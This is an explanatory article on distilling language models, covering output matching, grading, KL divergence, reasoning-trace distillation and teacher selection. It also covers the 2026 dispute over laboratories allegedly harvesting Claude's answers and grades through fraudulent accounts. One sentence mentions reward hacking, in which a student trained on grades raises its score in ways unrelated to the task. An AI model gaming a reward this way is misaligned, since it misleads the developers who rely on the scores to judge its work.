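# Model distillation by grading and by output matching: when each helps or harms the student

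## What a student model can learn from a stronger one

Model distillation trains one AI model, the student, using a signal from another, usually larger model, the teacher. Companies distil their flagship models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and they also use distillation to teach a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding, to a model that lacks it. The signal takes two broad forms. In output matching, the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's output. In grading, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores, ranks or criticises them without giving it an answer to copy. People often claim that grading is harmless and output matching harms the student. Whether that is right depends on what passes from the teacher to the student, which in turn depends on what a language model produces.

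### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rare one, a number, a comma. The full list of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

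$$p(a\mid c)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b\in V}e^{z_b}}$$

Here $c$ is the context (the prompt and whatever the model has written after it), $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 draws, and an odd choice early on changes the context for every later draw.

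A chatbot user sees only the tokens the model chose, but the model also outputs probabilities for all the others. Whoever runs the model can record these probabilities, which carry information that the written answer lacks. For example, if a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with 90% on Canberra and 8% on Sydney, the probabilities show that Sydney is the closest wrong answer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe this extra information as the main difference between learning from a teacher's probabilities and learning from a single correct label.

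### SFT, RL and KL divergence

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers from which the logits follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set of example answers and raises the probability of each token in them. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it reduces the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the example before position $t$. The loss is largest where the student gave the next token of the example a small probability, so SFT pushes hardest where the example departs from what the student would have written. It makes no difference to the procedure whether a person or a model wrote the example.

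Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the student without example answers. The student writes several answers to a prompt, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. Even a good answer gets no reward if the student never writes it.

The remaining tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree, and its value depends on the order in which they enter the formula. Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, in the same context. Forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution, so it penalises a student that gives little probability to something the teacher might well say:

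$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{a\in V} q(a\mid c)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)}$$

Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution, so it penalises a student that puts probability on tokens the teacher considers unlikely:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{a\in V} p(a\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{q(a\mid c)}$$

A small example shows how much the order matters. Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.49 to each of two good first words for a reply and 0.02 to a bad one. One student has settled on a single good word, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02. A second student spreads its probability across all three words, with 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Forward KL (with natural logarithms) is 1.57 for the first student and 0.42 for the second, so the second counts as a much closer copy even though it writes the bad word 40% of the time. Reverse KL is 0.62 for the first and 0.90 for the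 second, so the first counts as closer. A student large enough to copy the teacher exactly would score zero on both, but for a student that cannot, the choice of formula determines which of these two failures training tends to produce.

SFT on the teacher's text minimizes the forward KL. Nathan Lambert derives this in *Lecture 7* of his course on the later stages of language-model training. Averaged over text from the teacher, the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot affect.

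### Who writes the text, and what comes back

Methods for training a student with a teacher differ in where the training text comes from and in what feedback the teacher gives on it. These choices can be made separately. Song and Zheng give the example of GKD, a 2024 distillation method whose developers independently varied the share of student-written answers and the measure of disagreement between student and teacher.

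On-policy text comes from the current student. Text from any other source is off-policy, including text by the teacher, a human author or an earlier version of the same student. Off-model text is off-policy text written by a different model. Song and Zheng apply the word "current" strictly. An answer that the student wrote at the start of training becomes off-policy as the weights change, even if the teacher gives it a new score.

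An example helps show what the teacher sends back. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the student writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, so 398". The 58 should be 68.

The teacher can write its own solution, perhaps "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408". This is correct, but it uses a different method, so it doesn't address the student's mistake of writing 58 for 17 × 4. The teacher can instead supply a full probability distribution over tokens at each position of the student's answer. After "17 × 4 =", nearly all the probability would be on 68, which shows the student both that 58 is wrong and what should replace it. A score per token takes less computation. It compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to each token the student chose. The 58 would get a very bad score, but the student couldn't tell from it that the right token is 68. Song and Zheng stress that making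 a token less likely because the teacher gave it a low probability does not identify a useful replacement. The teacher can also give one score for the whole answer, here a zero, or rank the answer below another attempt that reached 408. Either shows the student that something was wrong, but not where. Finally, the teacher can write a critique, such as "check 17 × 4".

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the teacher returns | How the student trains |
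|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level distillation | The teacher | The text itself | SFT on the teacher's answers |
| Logit distillation | Usually the teacher or a fixed collection of documents | A probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position | The student lowers its KL divergence from the teacher, usually forward KL |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A score per token, or a full distribution | The student lowers its KL divergence from the teacher on its own text, usually reverse KL |
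| Grading | The student | One score or ranking per answer, or a written critique | RL, or training on pairs of better and worse answers |
| Filtering by a judge (rejection sampling) | The student, or another model | One score per answer, which decides whether to keep it | SFT on the answers that survive |

Filtering combines grading with output matching. The judge only grades the candidate answers, but the student then trains on the surviving ones by SFT, which treats every token as correct, including clumsy steps that happened not to spoil the answer. If the student wrote the candidates, the surviving text is close to what it would have written anyway. If another model wrote them, filtering amounts to sequence-level distillation with a quality check.

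Critiques are also hard to classify as grading or output matching, because the answer depends on how they are used. Lambert describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trained its model Composer 2.5. A judge checks the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and, when it finds one, inserts a hint into the text. The model is then trained to produce, without the hint, the continuation it would write with the hint. The critique is therefore used for output matching, with the same model as both teacher and student.

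The methods also require different kinds of access. Comparing probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and Lambert thinks this is partly why such methods thrive within one company's family of models. Texts, grades and critiques don't require a shared vocabulary, and any paying customer can request them by sending prompts to a company's model through its API.

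### The claim, and what would count as harm

Training on grades makes the better of a student's own answers more likely and adds no outside material. Output matching makes the student more likely to produce text it would not have written, whether or not it has the knowledge behind that text. This is a plausible argument for grading, but there is also a plausible argument for matching. The teacher's text at least contains the right answer, while a grade provides only one number per answer. Training may raise that number in ways that have nothing to do with the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

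The usual comparison between sequence-level distillation and grading also confounds who writes the text with what the teacher returns. When one method leaves a student worse off than the other, the result alone cannot show which difference was responsible. On-policy distillation separates the two by having the student write the text while still training it to match the teacher's outputs. Harm that disappears under on-policy distillation came from the off-model text, while harm that persists may come from matching itself.

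"Harm" needs the same care, since a student can improve on one measure and decline on another. Five kinds are open to measurement.

The most obvious harm from distillation is that the student gets worse at tasks the training did not target. A developer can detect this by running the same tests before and after training.

A student may also make more false statements. The relevant measure is the share of questions on which it says something false, with refusals counted separately, because a model that refuses every question says nothing false but is useless.

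Poor calibration is a different fault that a model can have at any level of accuracy. When a calibrated model's confidence is 80%, it is correct about 80% of the time. The standard check is to sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Sampling many answers to one prompt and counting how many differ in substance reveals a loss of variety. This loss matters even when every answer is acceptable. A model can become more reliable on its first attempt at a set of problems and still solve fewer of them in a hundred attempts, because it now tries the same approach each time. The best-known concern about lost variety is model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses rare facts and unusual styles. Lambert considers model collapse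 outdated as a general warning. He says it mostly affects a single model trained in a loop on its own unfiltered text, and that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Milder narrowing can still occur, and a quality filter can add to it if the judge favors a narrow range of answers.

The last kind is unwanted traits that nobody set out to teach, such as flattery, long-windedness or a political slant. Finding one takes a test for that particular trait, so somebody has to suspect it first.

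A falling training loss doesn't rule out any of the five, because it shows only that the student fits the signal better, and the signal may be a poor guide. Song and Zheng cite work from 2023 in which students closely imitated the style of a teacher's answers but remained less competent than the teacher.

Whether training harmed a student also depends on the comparison. The student may be worse than it was before training, or only worse than it would have been after an equal amount of some other training. Much of the evidence on the capacity gap uses the second comparison. Song and Zheng report that, for a fixed student size and amount of training text, stronger teachers produce better students up to a point, and then worse ones. Those students may still have learned a great deal, but they would have learned more from a weaker teacher. This is a good reason to choose a different teacher,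 but it isn't evidence that matching made the students lose abilities they had before.

### What the word "distillation" covers

In its narrow technical sense, which dates to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, distillation means training a student to match a teacher's full probability distribution. The term is now used more loosely. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, defined it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Lambert, replying to a complaint by the AI company Anthropic in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggested that "synthetic data" would be a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

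Grading is not distillation in the narrow sense, since the student doesn't match a distribution or copy text. It does fit the broader definition that Lambert quotes from his own textbook in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which covers written answers, preference data (judgments about which of two answers is better) and verification for RL. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also includes a model's judgments about which answers are better, and why, among the things another model can learn from.

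The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that distillation was happening during RL. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert objected that "that's not how distillation works" and that Chinese laboratories were not using the strongest American models as teachers during RL. He argued that graders in RL are messy, the gain would be modest, and nobody could afford to run a top model in that role. He granted that Anthropic had described a roughly similar pipeline but doubted that it had much effect. He therefore objects more to the size of the benefit than to the word "distillation", and his objection leaves open what a cheaper grader can do.

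### Harm to the student and lack of permission

Much of the public argument about distillation concerns harm to the teacher's owner, which is a separate question from whether the student gets better or worse. The same answers and grades change the student's weights in the same way whether or not the owner agreed to supply them.

Authorised distillation is normal practice. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists making smaller versions of flagship models and adapting models to specialised fields as accepted uses. It reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for uses that are not accepted. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that some developers, including OpenAI, sell distillation tools to business customers.

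The dispute became prominent on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the complaint was about collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic accused only DeepSeek of using Claude for grading. It wrote that DeepSeek had given Claude rubric-based grading tasks, in which the model marks an answer against a written list of criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model for RL. DeepSeek's operation was by far the smallest of the three, with just over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total, and grading was one of three purposes that Anthropic listed for it.

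Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described campaigns by seven laboratories in China and gave grading a larger part than the company's previous account had. According to the report, Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) used it to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data. In one campaign, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's top model and had Claude grade them, which combines sequence-level distillation from one teacher with filtering by another. The largest operation, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July and sought Claude's written-out reasoning for use in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

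Anthropic made all of these attributions itself. It based the February ones on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. In July, Moonshot denied that its model Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

People also disagree about what the wrongdoing was. Toner describes what the companies found as a breach of their terms of service. Anthropic goes further and objects on national security grounds, chiefly that copied models lack the original's safeguards. In the same *Interconnects* essay on the "panic", Lambert objects to the methods, namely false identities and deceptive prompts that extract reasoning the model's owner meant to hide. He regards distillation itself as standard practice across the industry, and points to Elon Musk, who answered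 "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert adds that the contract terms against building competing models had gone largely unenforced.

Both American companies have since reported much stronger defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, cites the company's own early evidence that harvested data has fallen by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, links this figure to a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. OpenAI reported that the success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning in an internal test fell from 54.0% to 0.2% between two versions of its Astra model. These figures reveal little about how far either company has curbed unauthorised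 grading, because a grade is a number or a short verdict, and a laboratory can use it without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI does look for a related pattern. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, users who score the models' responses are among the warning signs that the company's reviewers and software try to catch.

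## Training on the teacher's written answers

Sequence-level distillation is the easiest form of output matching to set up, because it needs only the teacher's text. A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that look bad and runs SFT on the rest. Some of the choices in this process affect the result much more than others. Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find out which (*OpenThoughts*, 2025). For each experiment, they built a data set of 31,600 questions with answers, used it to fine-tune the same student (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights) and averaged the student's scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science.

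The choice of questions made a large difference. Students trained on the best source of coding questions scored 17.2 points higher than students trained on the worst. Training on questions from two good sources beat training on a mixture of sixteen by about 5 points, and picking hard questions, or questions that draw long answers, beat picking at random by 4 to 6 points. When questions were scarce, the researchers could ask the teacher for sixteen answers to each one and lose little or nothing compared with using more questions.

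A developer can also prompt the teacher more carefully than the student will be prompted later. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, gave Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model elaborate instructions, such as to reason step by step before answering. They then trained two smaller Llama models to produce the teacher's answers from a short, plain prompt. On some data sets, the students matched the accuracy the teacher reached without examples in its prompt.

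Filtering the teacher's answers made almost no difference. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics problems and compared several ways of choosing half of them to keep. Choosing at random gave an average score of 41.6, while having a GPT model check the answers gave 40.0. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports little change from removing wrong answers. This is probably because a strong teacher's failed attempt at a hard problem still consists mostly of sound steps, which the student can learn from. That explanation wouldn't apply to questions of fact, where a wrong answer may contain nothing else useful.

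### Origin in machine translation

The method comes from Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who wanted translation software small enough to run on a phone. Earlier distillation matched the teacher's probabilities one word at a time. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, which means minimising

$$-\sum_{y} q(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

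where $q$ is the teacher, $p$ is the student and the sum runs over every possible output $y$. Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sentences of twenty words. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the teacher's whole distribution with a single output $\hat y$, which reduces the sum to $-\log p(\hat y\mid x)$, the ordinary SFT loss on one example. To find $\hat y$ they used beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences in parallel and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Their recipe was to train a teacher, run beam search over the training sentences, and train the student on the output.

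Training on the teacher's written answers worked surprisingly well for such a crude approximation. In English-to-German translation, a student with 84 million weights, choosing the most likely word at each step, scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after training on human translations alone. It scored 18.9 after training on the teacher's translations. The teacher, with 221 million weights, scored 17.7 when choosing words the same way and 19.5 with beam search. Training the student to match the teacher word by word had raised its score by only 0.7 from 14.7.

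Kim and Rush argued that a small student does better to learn one good translation of each sentence than to use its limited capacity on all the acceptable ones. The student's most likely translation held 0.9% of the total probability on average before distillation and 16.9% after, which fits this explanation. The student also got much worse at predicting the human translations in the test set, with perplexity (roughly, the number of words it was choosing between at each step) rising from 8.2 to 22.7. This trade-off suits a translator that gives one answer per sentence, but the loss of variety would be a drawback in a model that has to offer many different answers.

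### Where the pressure falls

Each SFT step pushes up the logit of the teacher's token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave that token, and pushes down every other logit in proportion to that other token's own probability. A teacher token with $p = 0.01$ adds 4.6 to the loss and gets a push of 0.99, while one with $p = 0.9$ adds 0.11 and gets a push of 0.1. In a 1,000-token answer with 950 tokens at 0.9 and 50 at 0.01, the 50 low-probability tokens account for about 70% of the loss and a third of the total push.

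Whether this helps depends on why the token was surprising. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the teacher began with 17 × 25 where the student would have begun with 17 × 20, so training pushes the student strongly toward the 25. It would push just as strongly toward an equally surprising turn of phrase, because the loss doesn't measure whether a token matters to the result.

A single sample from the teacher can push the student the wrong way. Suppose that in some context the teacher gives a token probability 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. The student already favors this token too much, but whenever the teacher happens to choose it, SFT raises its logit by another 0.4. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, call this a misleading gradient. Averaged over many samples from the same context, the push is in the right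 direction. The teacher chooses another token 70% of the time, and each of those samples lowers the logit by 0.6, so the average push is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, exactly the difference between the two models' probabilities. But a developer rarely has many samples from the same context, because after the first few dozen tokens of an answer the exact context almost never recurs. The errors then cancel only to the extent that the student treats similar contexts alike.

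Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud also found that the most useful parts of the teacher's answers were those to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a low one. Choosing more of this text for training improved the student's test scores. This is evidence against the idea that training a student on text it would not have written is harmful in itself.

In a related experiment, Yan and colleagues varied the teacher's sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A lower temperature makes the teacher choose its most likely tokens more often. They trained one copy of the student on 50,000 mathematics answers sampled at temperature 0.6 and another copy on 50,000 sampled at 1.0. The first copy fitted its training answers much more easily and reached a lower loss, but the second scored 1.4 points higher on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition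 for school students, and 4.2 points higher on the 2025 AIME. Doubling the second set to 100,000 answers didn't raise the 2024 score but added 2.8 points to the 2025 score, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the student was running out of capacity to learn from more varied answers. Kim and Rush's advice to copy only the most likely output therefore doesn't directly apply to mathematics, where a student may benefit from seeing several routes to the same solution.

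### From imitated style to reasoning

Early attempts to apply the method to chatbots hurt its reputation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the students had picked up its confident tone and tidy format without its accuracy, and on benchmarks they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT except on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

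In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek had produced this ability with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's paper, reports that a program checked the model's final answers and that the first version's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished model scored 79.8%. DeepSeek then passed much of this ability on to several much smaller models by running SFT on R1's written reasoning, with no RL for the students. After training on 800,000 examples, students with 7 and 14 billion weights scored 55.5% and 69.7%, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that shares R1's base but had no such reasoning training, scored 39.2%.

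Others soon did better with public data. Guha and colleagues scaled their best recipe up to 1.2 million examples to make the OpenThoughts-3 dataset, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the teacher. A 7-billion-weight student trained on this dataset scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15.3 points above DeepSeek's student of the same size. The researchers had not tuned the recipe to that test, because they kept it out of all their pipeline experiments. Their student also had a higher average score across twelve tests than the similarly sized models in their comparison that had gone through RL.

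To measure how the gains grow with more data, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant, on 400,000 of the same prompts. It reached 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Thinking Machines extrapolated from this trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, which works out to roughly 4 points per doubling. They did not run that experiment, and they warn that the trend might stall before then.

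By January 2026, Yan and colleagues had reported 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025 for a student with 4 billion weights, trained on 448,000 examples from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. These are the developer's own figures, and they overstate what copying alone can achieve, because the student was already a capable assistant model before this training and wrote part of the training text itself in the final stage.

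Reasoning traces explain much of the change since 2023. An ordinary chatbot answer may state a result without showing how to reach it. A trace includes the intermediate steps, along with checks and abandoned attempts, and the student can reuse these on a new problem. The amount of training text has also grown. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens, while the OpenThoughts-3 examples would total eight times as much if they averaged only 1,000 tokens each. The negative result from Gudibande and colleagues still holds in one respect, because the new students improved mainly on the kinds of task they trained on. The new scores don't show that copying a teacher's factual claims gives a student the knowledge behind them.

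### Compounding error

During SFT, the student always predicts the next token of a text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, the resulting context is unlike anything in the training data, and the student is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call the mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and the resulting buildup of mistakes compounding error.

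Small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every token the student has a 0.1% chance of writing something the teacher never would, independently of what came before. The chance that this happens at least once is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, in 1,000 tokens and under 10% in 100 tokens.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 2010, in work on teaching machines to act by imitation. Their learner makes $T$ decisions in a row. In the situations that the expert encounters, it chooses differently from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, where 0 is best. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

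$$J(\text{learner})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

The extra error can grow as $T^2$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake may spoil up to $T$ decisions. This pessimistically assumes that the learner may never recover. If it can always get back on course within a few steps, the extra error grows only in proportion to $T$.

For language models, the bound is useful as a warning but predicts actual performance poorly. With $T$ at 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, it permits an extra cost of 1,000, which is already the maximum possible over 1,000 decisions. Its definition of a mistake also suits driving better than language, where a student can write "hence" instead of the teacher's "so" without making an error. Even real errors are often reversible. In one passage, DeepSeek's first reasoning model stops partway through an algebra problem, writes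 "Wait, wait" and reworks the solution from an earlier step. Students that train on such traces see examples of recovery, though only from the teacher's mistakes, not their own.

Test scores show that most of a student's departures from the teacher's writing do not ruin the answer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token solutions would be correct. But students trained on traces of thousands of tokens solve more than half of the AIME problems.

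Training on the teacher's written answers still does some harm. Yan and colleagues observed that their student's answers differed in length from its training examples and sometimes drifted into states that led to a wrong answer. They therefore had the student write full answers, cut these off at random points and asked the teacher to finish them. They then trained the student on the continuations that passed a quality filter. A small amount of this data improved the scores further and made the answers shorter. The student still learns by copying the teacher's text, but that text now continues from the student's own partial answers.

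### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Guha and colleagues found that the teacher with higher test scores did not produce the better student in mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on one coding test, by 8 on graduate-level science questions and by 23 on Indian engineering entrance problems. Yet students trained on QwQ's mathematics answers averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests, against 64.8 for students trained on R1's. However, the students trained on QwQ's mathematics answers did worse on coding than those trained on R1's.

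Panigrahi and colleagues tested fifteen teachers from five model families, each sampled at eight temperatures. For a student with about 1 billion weights learning school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's was only 0.11, where 1 would mean that better teachers always produced better students. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-weight Llama model, produced a student that solved 44.5% of the problems, 7.7 percentage points below the best student in the experiment.

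GRACE is a score for finding a good teacher without training a student for every candidate. It uses the student's gradients, which are the weight changes that training on a given answer would produce. A developer takes a small sample of each teacher's answers (in the experiments, four answers to each of 512 questions) and computes the gradient for each answer before any training. A good teacher has to meet two conditions that tend to conflict: its answers should not require large changes to the student, and they should be varied enough to teach it something. Neither condition is enough alone. An untrained student acting as its own teacher scored highest on variety because its answers were close to random, and training on them left it with an accuracy of 4%.

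GRACE combines the two by dividing the sample $D$ into $C$ parts (ten in the experiments) and computing

$$\mathrm{GRACE}(D)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})^{-1}\,\Sigma(D_i)\right)$$

Here $\Sigma(D_i)$ measures how large the gradients from part $i$ are in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})$ measures how common each direction is among the gradients from the other parts. Multiplying by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma(D_{-i})$ gives a large gradient heavy weight when few gradients from the other parts point the same way. A low score is good. *Principled Teacher Selection for Knowledge Distillation*, an informal account by the same researchers, gives the intuition that if removing a few answers would greatly change the update, what the student learns from them is unlikely to carry over to new questions.

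On GSM8K, the score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. Choosing the teacher by this score produced a student within 0.3 points of the best and 7.4 points better than choosing the most accurate teacher did. On MATH, a harder data set, the gain was 2 points for a student with 3 billion weights. The main evidence comes from mathematics and from students of 1 to 3 billion weights. The researchers also acknowledge that a teacher that endlessly repeats itself could earn a misleadingly good score.

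GRACE favors small gradients, which seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that students learn most where the teacher is confident and they are not. Both results can be right because the settings differ. Yan and colleagues chose among one teacher's answers for a student that was already fairly capable, whereas GRACE compares different teachers for very small students with no assistant training. GRACE also accepts large gradients if many answers share their direction, since an unfamiliar method is easier to learn when it recurs throughout a teacher's work than when each answer introduces an unrelated one.

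*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Yuetai Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that student models of 3 billion weights or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers, and often learned more from short, simple solutions. Panigrahi and colleagues cite this result as a reason for leaving long-reasoning teachers out of their experiments. But Yan and colleagues' student was only slightly larger and learned a great deal from long traces, so the result doesn't set a fixed size limit. The student's prior knowledge probably matters as much as its size.

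Students that do learn from long traces can also pick up the traces' faults. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distilled models tend to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning, which makes a small model slower and more expensive to run. In a more extreme case, described in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), researchers asked a teacher to think through how it would summarise a court opinion without writing the summary, and trained students on the result. When asked for a summary, the students often kept reasoning instead. The researchers avoided this by training on the same reasoning text with the ordinary request for a summary as the prompt. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) designs the reasoning for a particular student, building it around an answer already known to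 be correct, rather than using whatever a stronger model wrote.

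## Matching the teacher's token probabilities

A written answer gives the student only one token per position, so the gradient from a single sample can be misleading. Logit distillation instead uses the teacher's whole distribution at each position. The gradient on each logit then always equals the difference between the two models' probabilities, whereas SFT gives this gradient only on average over many samples.

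A developer can compare the two models on any text, including text neither wrote. Logit distillation therefore also works in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Much of the evidence on when logit distillation helps comes from this stage.

### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to compress an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, into one network that needs little enough computation to serve many users. They argued that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned about how to generalise. The label on a photo of a BMW gives only the right answer, whereas a good image classifier also gives the photo a tiny chance of being a garbage truck,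 which is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot.

Near-miss probabilities are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that a network considers a 3 with probability $10^{-6}$ and a 7 with probability $10^{-9}$, while for another 2 the numbers are the other way round. The ratio shows which 2 looks like a 3, yet both numbers contribute almost nothing to the loss. Their solution was to raise the softmax temperature $T$:

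$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, the first network would give them probabilities of about 93%, 6% and 1% at $T=5$, and 54%, 27% and 19% at $T=20$. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then runs at $T=1$ after training.

When the correct answers are available, the student can train on them as well. The combined loss is

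$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{true}}+\alpha\,T^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)})$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{true}}$ is the usual loss on the correct answers, $q^{(T)}$ and $p^{(T)}$ are the softened probabilities of teacher and student, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers. The factor $T^2$ keeps this balance steady. A high temperature shrinks the differences between the two models' probabilities by roughly $1/T$, and dividing the student's logits by $T$ shrinks the gradient by another $1/T$. Without the correction, raising $T$ from 1 to 20 would cut the teacher's influence by a factor of about 400.

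At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the teacher's logits, including the strongly negative ones for options the teacher considers very unlikely. Ordinary training barely constrains those logits, so they may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that a very small student did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that such a student does better when it ignores the strongly negative logits.

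"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment in which a large teacher network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits and a smaller student network made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's soft targets, it made 74. The comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the student's baseline had no safeguard against overfitting. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number, which controlled how readily the student answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

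Language models usually don't need softening, probably because many tokens can reasonably come next in ordinary text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried several temperatures and got the best students at $T=1$. They suspect that higher temperatures helped in earlier studies because those studies trained repeatedly on the same data.

### Forward or reverse KL

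Hinton's loss uses forward KL. In the earlier example, the teacher gave two good words 0.49 each and a bad word 0.02. Forward KL was lower for the student that spread its probability over all three words, and reverse KL was lower for the one that committed to a single good word. Forward KL weights the bad word by only 0.02, so the spread student's frequent use of it has little effect on that student's total, while neglecting a good word adds 1.91 to the committed student's. In reverse KL, the bad word adds 1.20 to the spread student's total, and the committed student is not penalized for leaving out a good word.

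A language model can in principle output any three probabilities. The limit arises because it uses the same weights for a vast number of contexts, so a small student may be able to fit one context better only by fitting others worse.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used this argument to criticise standard distillation. They argued that when a model writes freely, the teacher's distribution has far more peaks than a small student can represent. Forward KL then makes the student put probability between the peaks, on text the teacher would almost never write. They trained with reverse KL instead, which requires sampling text from the student.

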